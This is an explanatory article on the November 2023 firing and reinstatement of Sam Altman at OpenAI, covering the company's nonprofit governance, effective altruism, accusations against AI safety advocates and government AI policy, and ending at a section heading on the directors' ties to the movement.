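# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and suspicion of AI safety motives

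## OpenAI, effective altruism and distrust of safety advocates before November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Five days later Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors had left the board.

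The directors gave no details about the firing at the time, and many people in technology and politics interpreted it as a seizure of power by effective altruists. Many members of this philanthropic movement think AI could cause human extinction. The interpretation, called the coup reading below, persisted after the crisis. Critics of AI regulation later made the same charge against fairly modest proposals, such as rules requiring developers to test their most powerful models and report the results.

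Much of the suspicion of AI safety advocates' motives predated the firing. In the twelve months before it, effective altruism's best-known donor lost his fortune and was convicted of fraud, prominent researchers accused AI companies of spreading fear to hold back their rivals, and reporters in London and Washington traced money from the movement's largest funder to people working on AI policy. Any claim that November 2023 was a turning point has to take that year into account.

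### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with the California attorney general, irrevocably dedicates its property to charitable and educational purposes and rules out private gain. The founders, who included Altman and Elon Musk, pledged $1 billion. Large AI models need very expensive computing, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the pledge, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

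In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up a company that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) described it as "capped-profit", meaning that investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Everyone who invested or joined agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

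OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board alone would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. That decision mattered commercially because, as The Economist noted, Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI.

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), by three specialists in nonprofit and tax law, describes how the nonprofit controlled the group's other entities. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which ran both the capped-profit partnership and a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority share. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

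Microsoft had invested $13 billion on these terms but had no seat on the board, according to Confino (2023) in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. The venture capital firms that had invested, including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Andreessen Horowitz, had no seats either. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors had no vote. Microsoft could do nothing to stop the board, according to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). Investors did have informal leverage, since they could withhold future funding and Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models.

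Under OpenAI's bylaws, filed in 2017, the board could remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. Board meetings required 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act without a meeting only if all directors agreed in writing. But the directors were also the corporation's "members", the body that elects and removes directors, and as members a bare majority could act by signing a document, without a meeting or notice to the others. A majority could therefore remove a dissenting director in writing, and the remaining directors could then act unanimously without a meeting.

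OpenAI's board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, reducing the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left that year, and the board did not replace them. The remaining directors were three co-founders (Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Some of the outsiders had links to effective altruism, and those links later became central to the interpretation of the crisis as a coup.

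OpenAI declares in its Charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," a duty no court could easily apply. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the directors still owed the ordinary duties of directors of a nonprofit corporation, including loyalty to it. The firm saw no apparent breach, unless the directors had acted mainly to keep themselves in office as an "effective altruist" bloc. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that directors who doubted they could supervise their chief executive were acting responsibly if they removed him for that reason. The board's power to fire Altman was a deliberate part of OpenAI's structure. It had been public since 2019, and investors had accepted it in writing. It lasted in roughly this form until October 2025, when the nonprofit became a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation and holds conventional shares in it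 (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to charities that could show results. It drew on Peter Singer's older argument that a person who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so, however far away the sufferer lives. Early recommendations included mosquito nets and deworming pills.

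Some effective altruists extended the argument from people who live far away to people who will live in the future, a view supporters call longtermism. If future people count as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction may do more good than almost anything else. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had persuaded many longtermists that AI was the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. Such estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and many effective altruists never agreed that they justified giving AI risk priority.

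The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It spent far more on global health than on AI, but few other donors cared about AI risk, so its grants paid for much of the field. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The company listed him among its directors in its 2019 announcement. People with effective-altruist connections had therefore sat openly on the board for years before 2023.

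Until late 2022 the most famous effective altruist was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As a student he had taken up "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by making a lot of money and donating it. His FTX Future Fund, started in February 2022, gave heavily to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI founded by its former staff. In November 2022 customers discovered that FTX could not return their deposits. The exchange went bankrupt within days, and the Future Fund's staff resigned.

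FTX's collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation as well as its finances. Reporters found that leaders of the movement had been warned about Bankman-Fried years earlier but kept accepting his donations. Critics also argued that weighing everything by its expected benefit might lead someone to justify fraud as serving the greater good. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so American readers had recently followed a month of trial coverage when effective altruism returned to the headlines. Although the FTX scandal has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, it is fair evidence about the judgement of the people who trusted Bankman-Fried, and it made listeners less inclined to accept the movement's warnings about AI.

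### The open letters and the charge of distraction

ChatGPT came out in the same month as the FTX collapse, and within half a year AI risk had moved from specialist forums to the front pages, largely because of two public statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe), published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, which had received Open Philanthropy money, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This time Altman signed, along with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

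The sharpest early reply to the pause letter came from people who wanted more regulation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, responded within days. They agreed with parts of the letter, including its proposal to label AI-generated material, but objected that the signatories had focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without consent, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case that week. After the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* argued in an editorial that talk of doomsday suited technology companies and held back regulation of present harms.

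In Britain, critics directed the complaint at government policy. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million and called an international AI Safety Summit for 1 and 2 November 2023, both focused on the most capable "frontier" models. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, recorded criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and its "doom-laden" emphasis on hypothetical risks. PoliticsHome reported a survey by the consultancy Global Counsel that found political, business and academic figures highly critical of the priority given to existential risk over problems such as bias. At a Royal Society event covered by Computer Weekly, panellists including Ben Brooks, policy head at the AI company Stability AI, complained that extreme risks were drawing attention away from harms already happening. One researcher quoted in the University of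 Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* objected that a decade of work on AI ethics was "effectively being ignored".

This charge is about effects, and it can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. It is also partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk from AI did not make them less worried about its immediate harms. That answers the claim about public attention, but not the Oxford researchers' concern about summit agendas and government budgets, where time or money given to one thing is unavailable for others. The summit organisers denied that they meant to play down wider harms, and they included a session on AI's effects on society in the programme.

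### Altman's request for licences and the charge of self-interest

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new federal agency that would grant and revoke licences for AI systems above some threshold of capability. Senators remarked on how rare it was for an executive to ask for regulation, while others inferred that the proposal would serve OpenAI's interests. A company with lawyers and billions of dollars can get a licence more easily than a start-up can. Developers who publish their models for anyone to use would find it harder still, since they cannot control how the models are used afterwards. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a company or group shapes rules to serve its own interests, for instance by burdening rivals. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who testified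 beside Altman and also favoured an agency, warned the senators of this danger.

By autumn 2023, some of the most eminent people in the field were making the accusation openly. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote at the end of October that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies that did not want to compete with open-source software were stirring up fear that AI would cause human extinction.

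The alleged motive was plausible, since Altman's company stood to gain from some versions of what he proposed. But he had also told the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects below the threshold. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels to lighten the European Union's AI Act, which suggests that it wanted rules it could accept and fits less well with a plan to burden the industry with regulation. Some of the accusers had interests too. Meta was giving away its Llama models and would have suffered under a licensing regime. None of this settles whether licensing was a good idea. Commercial self-interest also cannot explain the concerns of people like Bengio, a university professor with no frontier model to protect, or Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, who left Google that May to speak freely about the risks.

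### Fellows, advisers and the charge of ideological capture

The accusation closest to the later view of the board crisis as a coup was that safety advocates were sincere and that their sincerity was the problem. Gebru had made this argument in *Wired* on 30 November 2022, weeks after FTX failed. She described effective altruism as a wealthy ideology whose money had drawn students, laboratories and companies into its own idea of "AI safety", and which was helping to build the systems it warned about. In autumn 2023, reporters began applying the idea to governments.

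In September 2023, Politico in London published an article headlined *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. "Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. The article described effective altruists as steering Britain to focus on distant dangers, but also as broadly wanting superintelligent AI pursued at all costs. The second claim is strange, because many effective altruists had just backed a pause in AI development.

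The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, examined the members of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce individually in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). The report described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest" involving technology companies and government, and identified several members as adherents of effective altruism. Byline Times published a version of the findings as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The main example was Paul Christiano, an advisory board member who had worked at OpenAI. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky when the funder made its $30 million grant to OpenAI. By 2023, Karnofsky was advising Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which was a partner of the taskforce. Christiano was also a director of Ought, a nonprofit that had received $5 million from the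 FTX fund.

These connections were real, and readers were entitled to know of them. Open Philanthropy had itself disclosed the shared house when it announced the grant. But the article conflated several different things. It defined effective altruism as centring on earning to give, which was only one of the movement's strategies. Some of its examples had nothing to do with the movement, such as Google's funding of Bengio's institute in Montreal, or the money DeepMind's founders had put into a firm co-founded by Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the summit. The advisory board on which Christiano sat also included a deputy national security adviser, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a senior doctor, all of whom seemed unlikely to be effective altruists.

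In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) summarised for *Fortune* an October Politico story about Open Philanthropy, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI with senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed many of the fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured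 influence*.

Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest. They worried that the fellows would pull Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies now. This was the distraction charge again, with an account of how the distraction would happen. Open Philanthropy's ties to the leading laboratories added the suspicion of self-interest, because it had funded OpenAI and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The news story therefore contained all three accusations.

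Lazzaro called the influence covert. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 act that lets nonprofits pay people to work in government, and scientific societies had similarly been placing fellows in Congress since the 1970s to make up for its lack of technical staff. For scale, Lazzaro noted in the same piece that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But the fellows worked inside the offices they might influence, and a single donor with a strong view about AI had paid for so many of them. Those are reasonable grounds for wanting disclosure. Showing capture would have required evidence of a decision that came out differently because of a fellow. The senators' licensing ideas and hearings didn't need that explanation, since Altman had asked for licences on live television.

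The three accusations are also hard to reconcile, which the critics who made them seldom noticed. The claim that laboratories invented the danger to keep out competitors implies that they did not believe in it, while the claim that they were in the grip of an ideology implies that they did. Different people probably had different motives, but a critic who argues this needs evidence about particular people. Each accusation also supports a different remedy: exempting small developers if the problem is self-interest, covering present harms in the same law if it is distraction, and publishing who pays whom if it is hidden ideological influence.

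### Andreessen's manifesto

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen attributed AI safety advocacy to both ideology and self-interest. He borrowed an economist's account of American Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" profited from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists were true believers in doom, some of them members of something like a cult, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that people whose salaries or grants depended on alarm were probably bootleggers too, whatever they believed. Andreessen could use this scheme to dismiss any safety advocates, the sincere as dupes and the rest as profiteers, without considering their proposals.

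Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on 16 October. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he argued that habitually regulating new technology and dwelling on its bad effects would deprive humanity of breakthroughs on the scale of vaccines and electricity. 404 Media highlighted the most notorious line, that impeding AI "is a form of murder", by which he meant that people would die whom AI would have saved if nobody had stopped its development. He then listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas, not bad people. The list began with "existential risk" and later included "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

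Andreessen's list included both Gebru's field and Bostrom's. People who studied biased algorithms and people who feared extinction had spent the year criticising each other, but Andreessen treated them as the same obstacle. His "patron saints" included the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible and chose its name to taunt effective altruism. Andreessen was a leading investor whose firm held a stake in OpenAI, and a month before the firing he was already treating concern about AI risk as hostile to progress and to life.

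Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) drew the opposite lesson from FTX, arguing that the testimony then coming out of the Bankman-Fried trial showed what happens when a company chasing growth ignores risk management.

### What governments were proposing

The measures under discussion were mostly less dramatic than the debate around them. No government was considering the pause proposed in the March letter, whose signatories had also called for ordinary policy tools, including audits, labelling of AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary promises to the White House to have outsiders test their systems before release and to protect their models from theft. In September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published the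 most demanding American plan, an outline with no accompanying bill. It would have required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went furthest in practice. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require companies to notify the government if they were training or planning to train a very powerful model. They had to report how they were protecting the model from theft and what their safety tests had found, including tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report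 them.

Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule probably covered no language model then in use. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release models, and it gave officials no new power to block a model that did badly in its tests. It directed NIST, the standards agency, to write testing guidelines. Long sections dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and consumer protection, which critics of the extinction debate had said governments were neglecting.

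The immediate opposition to the order was mainly commercial. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, attacked it as red tape that would keep new competitors out of the market. On 3 November, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, with LeCun and some company founders, sent Biden a letter arguing that the order defined powerful models too broadly and that its reporting requirements would burden small companies and open-source developers.

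## The firing and return of Sam Altman, 17 to 22 November 2023

The public saw no sign that month that Altman's job was in danger. On 6 November he presented new products at OpenAI's first developer conference, where Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, joined him on stage. On 16 November he spoke on a panel at a summit of Asia-Pacific governments in San Francisco. Fortune (2023) had reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating a sale of employees' shares to investors that would value the company at $86 billion.

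On the day of the panel, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, four of the six directors, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026) described the document in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, which covered the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Four was a bare majority, so the board could not have fired Altman without his co-founder Sutskever.

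### Friday: "not consistently candid"

Most of what outsiders learned about the firing itself came from Brockman, in a post that Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed in full. On Thursday night Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined the video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12.19 and sent him a link to a call at 12.23. Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but was "vital to the company" and would keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. Murati had known since the night before. A person familiar with the events told Axios that Microsoft learned of the firing roughly a minute before the public did.

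In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the decision followed a "deliberative review process". The board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They said they no longer had confidence in him and remained committed to OpenAI's mission. They gave no example of anything Altman had misstated or concealed and did not mention a disagreement about safety. This left people to guess what he might have lied about, and according to Field, conspiracy theories started circulating on X at once.

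The directors had presented Brockman's demotion as an orderly change, in which he would give up the chairmanship and report to the new chief executive. He quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted in an update that three senior researchers followed him that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. The other two were Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor. By Friday night, the public had only one sentence explaining the firing, but anyone could work out who had voted for it, because the announcement listed the four remaining directors and Brockman had posted that all of them were on the call with Altman.

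### The weekend: talks, a share sale and a third chief executive

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance or to anything connected with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called the problem a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios published the memo in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023).

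Lightcap and his colleagues had spoken to the directors several times since the announcement, so his denial deserved some weight. But the firing had surprised him, he was trying to steady a frightened company, and a "breakdown in communication" was much milder than what the directors had alleged. His memo did not end the speculation that had already begun. That same day, Fortune (2023) said the cause was unclear but described a leading early theory that the firing arose from the strain between OpenAI's charitable origins and its commercial success. It linked this strain to a wider split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers".

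The firing put the employees' share sale in doubt. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which was in its final stages and might have closed as soon as December, according to The Information. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

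Talks about Altman's return continued through the weekend, while his advisers tried to influence press coverage. On Sunday afternoon he posted a photograph of himself in OpenAI's offices holding a visitor's badge, with the caption "First and last time I ever wear one of these." Many people concluded that he would be chief executive again by evening. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman, but the directors were looking for another chief executive and had approached Anthropic about a merger. On Sunday night Sutskever told the staff that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would take over as the company's third chief executive in three days.

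The directors stood by their decision in a statement that Sunday. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required. The statement was blunter than Friday's announcement but gave no more examples.

The directors were more forthcoming in private than in public. The evidence in *Musk v. Altman* included 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from early on Sunday evening. When Altman asked how the discussions were going, Murati answered "directionally very bad". She told him that the directors had explained to her all their reasons for thinking he could not be chief executive. When he asked who would replace her, she wrote "rando twitch guy".

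Shortly before midnight in San Francisco, Nadella posted that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). He also wrote that he looked forward to getting to know Shear, and Microsoft now stood to benefit whichever side won.

About an hour later, Shear (2023) introduced himself in a long post on X. He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to produce a full report on the events, and said he would push for significant changes in governance if necessary. He also criticised the people who had just hired him, writing that the process and communications around the firing had gone "very badly". In a postscript, he said that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific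 disagreement on safety" and that its reasons were completely different.

Shear's denial was the most direct public evidence that week against the idea that fear of AI had motivated the firing, and he had put the question to the directors himself. It was still secondhand, and he had been considering the job for less than a day. The word "specific" also left open the possibility that the directors had a general distrust of Altman, which might have worried them more because of what they thought AI could do. People immediately replied to ask what the reason was, and he did not tell them. His own opinions made the denial harder to believe. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) pointed out that Shear had publicly favoured slowing down work on advanced AI, and anyone who already suspected the board of wanting to slow OpenAI down could take his appointment as confirmation.

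### The employee letter

On Monday 20 November the staff responded with a letter to the board. Early reports put the number of signatures at around 500. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times account carried by The Irish Times, reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Another widely used count is 745, and either figure is about 97% of the company.

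The signatories accused the directors of jeopardising OpenAI's work by the way they had removed Altman and Brockman. They complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations, and they quoted a remark that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a position for everyone, unless all the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. They also wanted two new lead independent directors. In the closing paragraph, which MoneyCentral reproduced, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director.

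Murati's signature came first and, more surprisingly, Sutskever signed too. Just before the letter became public, he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do all he could to reunite the company, as TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign* recorded. Staff had been pressing him all weekend to change sides. He did not say that Altman had been candid or that the complaints against Altman were false. After his reversal, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the only directors still defending the decision, which had needed four votes.

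The 97% majority is better evidence of what the employees wanted than of whether the board's accusation was true. Hardly any of them could have known what Altman had or had not told the directors, though they had seen how the board handled the announcement and were well placed to judge that. Murati and Sutskever knew far more, and both signed even though, according to testimony at the trial, their own concerns about Altman had strengthened the directors' case against him. Evidently a person could believe that Altman had serious faults as a chief executive and still want him back.

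At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore Altman, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). This reason for restoring him has nothing to do with his honesty. Her fear was reasonable. On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI's customers were already making enquiries at its rivals Anthropic and Cohere. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of any OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs.

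The employees also had a lot of money at stake. The Information reported that investors were preparing to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, from employees and other holders. Split evenly among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The actual split was certainly uneven, and former employees and outside investors could sell too, but for many of the staff it must have been the largest payment of their lives. Thrive, the firm leading the purchase, was also leading investors' efforts to reinstate Altman. Anyone who expected to sell in December had a strong financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of him.

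Microsoft's offer made signing less risky, since anyone who quit would still have a job. Leaving would have been much less attractive than threatening to leave, because a mass departure would have wrecked the value of the shares the employees hoped to sell. The directors may have seen that the staff had good reason to hope they would never have to act on the threat. On Monday the directors were ready to test whether employees would really quit, a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times, but the threat was never tested.

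Money cannot be the whole explanation, and it is impossible to separate from loyalty, anger at the board and the awkwardness of being one of the few who had not signed. The company also did not divide neatly into people who cared about safety and people who cared about growth. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans, also called on the board to resign, the Sun Journal reported. If the firing was an attempt by safety-minded people to take over OpenAI, they failed to win the support of one of its most senior safety researchers.

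Investors also applied pressure, and some explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. Less than a day after Shear's appointment, Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on him to quit. Nadella said in television interviews that he did not know who would be running OpenAI on Tuesday morning and that he would support Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. Late on Monday Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were continuing and would resume when everyone had slept.

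### The terms of Altman's return

On Tuesday 21 November the public knew that the two sides were talking, but not how closely Microsoft was involved. Altman texted that day with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire described the messages after lawyers introduced an unredacted version at the trial. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

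By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, with himself as chief executive but without a seat. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman, who was not enthusiastic either, replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the others could live with him. Musk's lawyers presented the exchange as proof that Microsoft had influence over a charity in which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Both descriptions fit the messages. Microsoft had no right to choose OpenAI's directors, but it was giving its opinion on individual candidates because Altman, whom they would supervise, had asked for it.

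The parties reached an agreement late that night, and it was widely reported by Wednesday 22 November. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported Altman's return and the appointments of Taylor and Summers to the board, with Taylor as chair. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and only D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Altman also agreed to an investigation into the events.

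The employees had asked for every director to leave, but D'Angelo stayed. The outgoing directors gave up control, but they kept Altman off the board for the time being and secured a promise of an outside investigation into his conduct. Some people had seen Shear's appointment as evidence of a plot to slow OpenAI down, but when he lost the job after about 72 hours, he wrote on X that he was "deeply pleased" and that this path had maximised safety, according to Fortune (2023).

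The arrangement became formal on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor published messages to the staff. Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and boasted that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor had come back. Microsoft, which had been given one minute's notice of the firing, got an observer on the board who could attend but not vote. Taylor and Summers formed the committee to oversee the review, and on 8 December Taylor announced that they had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The investigation reported to two directors who owed their seats to the deal that had restored Altman. Their oversight does not make the findings wrong, but it was a weaker guarantee than the independent inquiry and full report that Shear had promised.

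The firing delayed the share sale, but it still closed in February 2024 at the original valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

### Why the directors said so little

Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had told almost nobody about the firing beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them if he found out. That explains why Microsoft got a minute's warning and most of the management got none, but not why the directors stayed so vague once he was gone and they were losing the argument in public.

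The directors seem to have avoided giving a detailed public account largely because of where their evidence came from. Murati and Sutskever had supplied a good part of it, and Murati was now running the company. A detailed account would have exposed her as a source to the staff she was supposed to be calming. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal later reported that the directors felt unable to disclose her part for this reason, and that they had counted on her support. At the trial, Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could have done that, by telling her colleagues that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner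 had her own conduct to defend, but the text messages support her on one point, that Murati had heard the board's reasons and was still working to reverse its decision.

The board probably had other motives for its silence. A detailed public accusation of lying can lead to a defamation suit, and by Monday investors were talking to lawyers. Over the weekend the directors were also discussing Altman's possible return, which would have been hard to arrange if they had just publicly accused him of specific lies. Witnesses at the 2026 trial said the board had followed bad legal advice when it fired him, though experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was more likely to blame. Whatever the reasons, the silence was a serious mistake. The directors were asking 770 people to accept the loss of a popular chief executive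 and possibly a great deal of money, without giving them any information to judge whether it was worth it.

Journalists had to rely on anonymous sources, who contradicted the official denials. Bloomberg reported that Altman and the board had clashed over commercialisation, safety and the speed of development, while The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* included both reports alongside Shear's statement that safety was not the cause. On the same Monday, OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) attributed the firing to "an apparent rift" over how to balance safety against the release of new products. A careful reader on 22 November could have concluded that the directors distrusted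 Altman, but not why, or how much their views about AI had to do with it. Nadella, who had spent five days at the centre of the crisis, testified in 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the words "consistently candid".

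## How the firing came to be called an effective-altruist coup

The directors did not explain the firing, so people looked for a reason in who had carried it out. Two of the four who had voted for it, Toner and McCauley, had close ties to effective altruism. The ties were easy to confirm, and a reporter had written about them four days before the firing. By Saturday afternoon technology investors on X were blaming "doomers". By Sunday the chief executive of a large company had raised the possibility of an effective-altruist coup, and by Monday the idea had appeared in the business press.

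### The directors' connections to the movement

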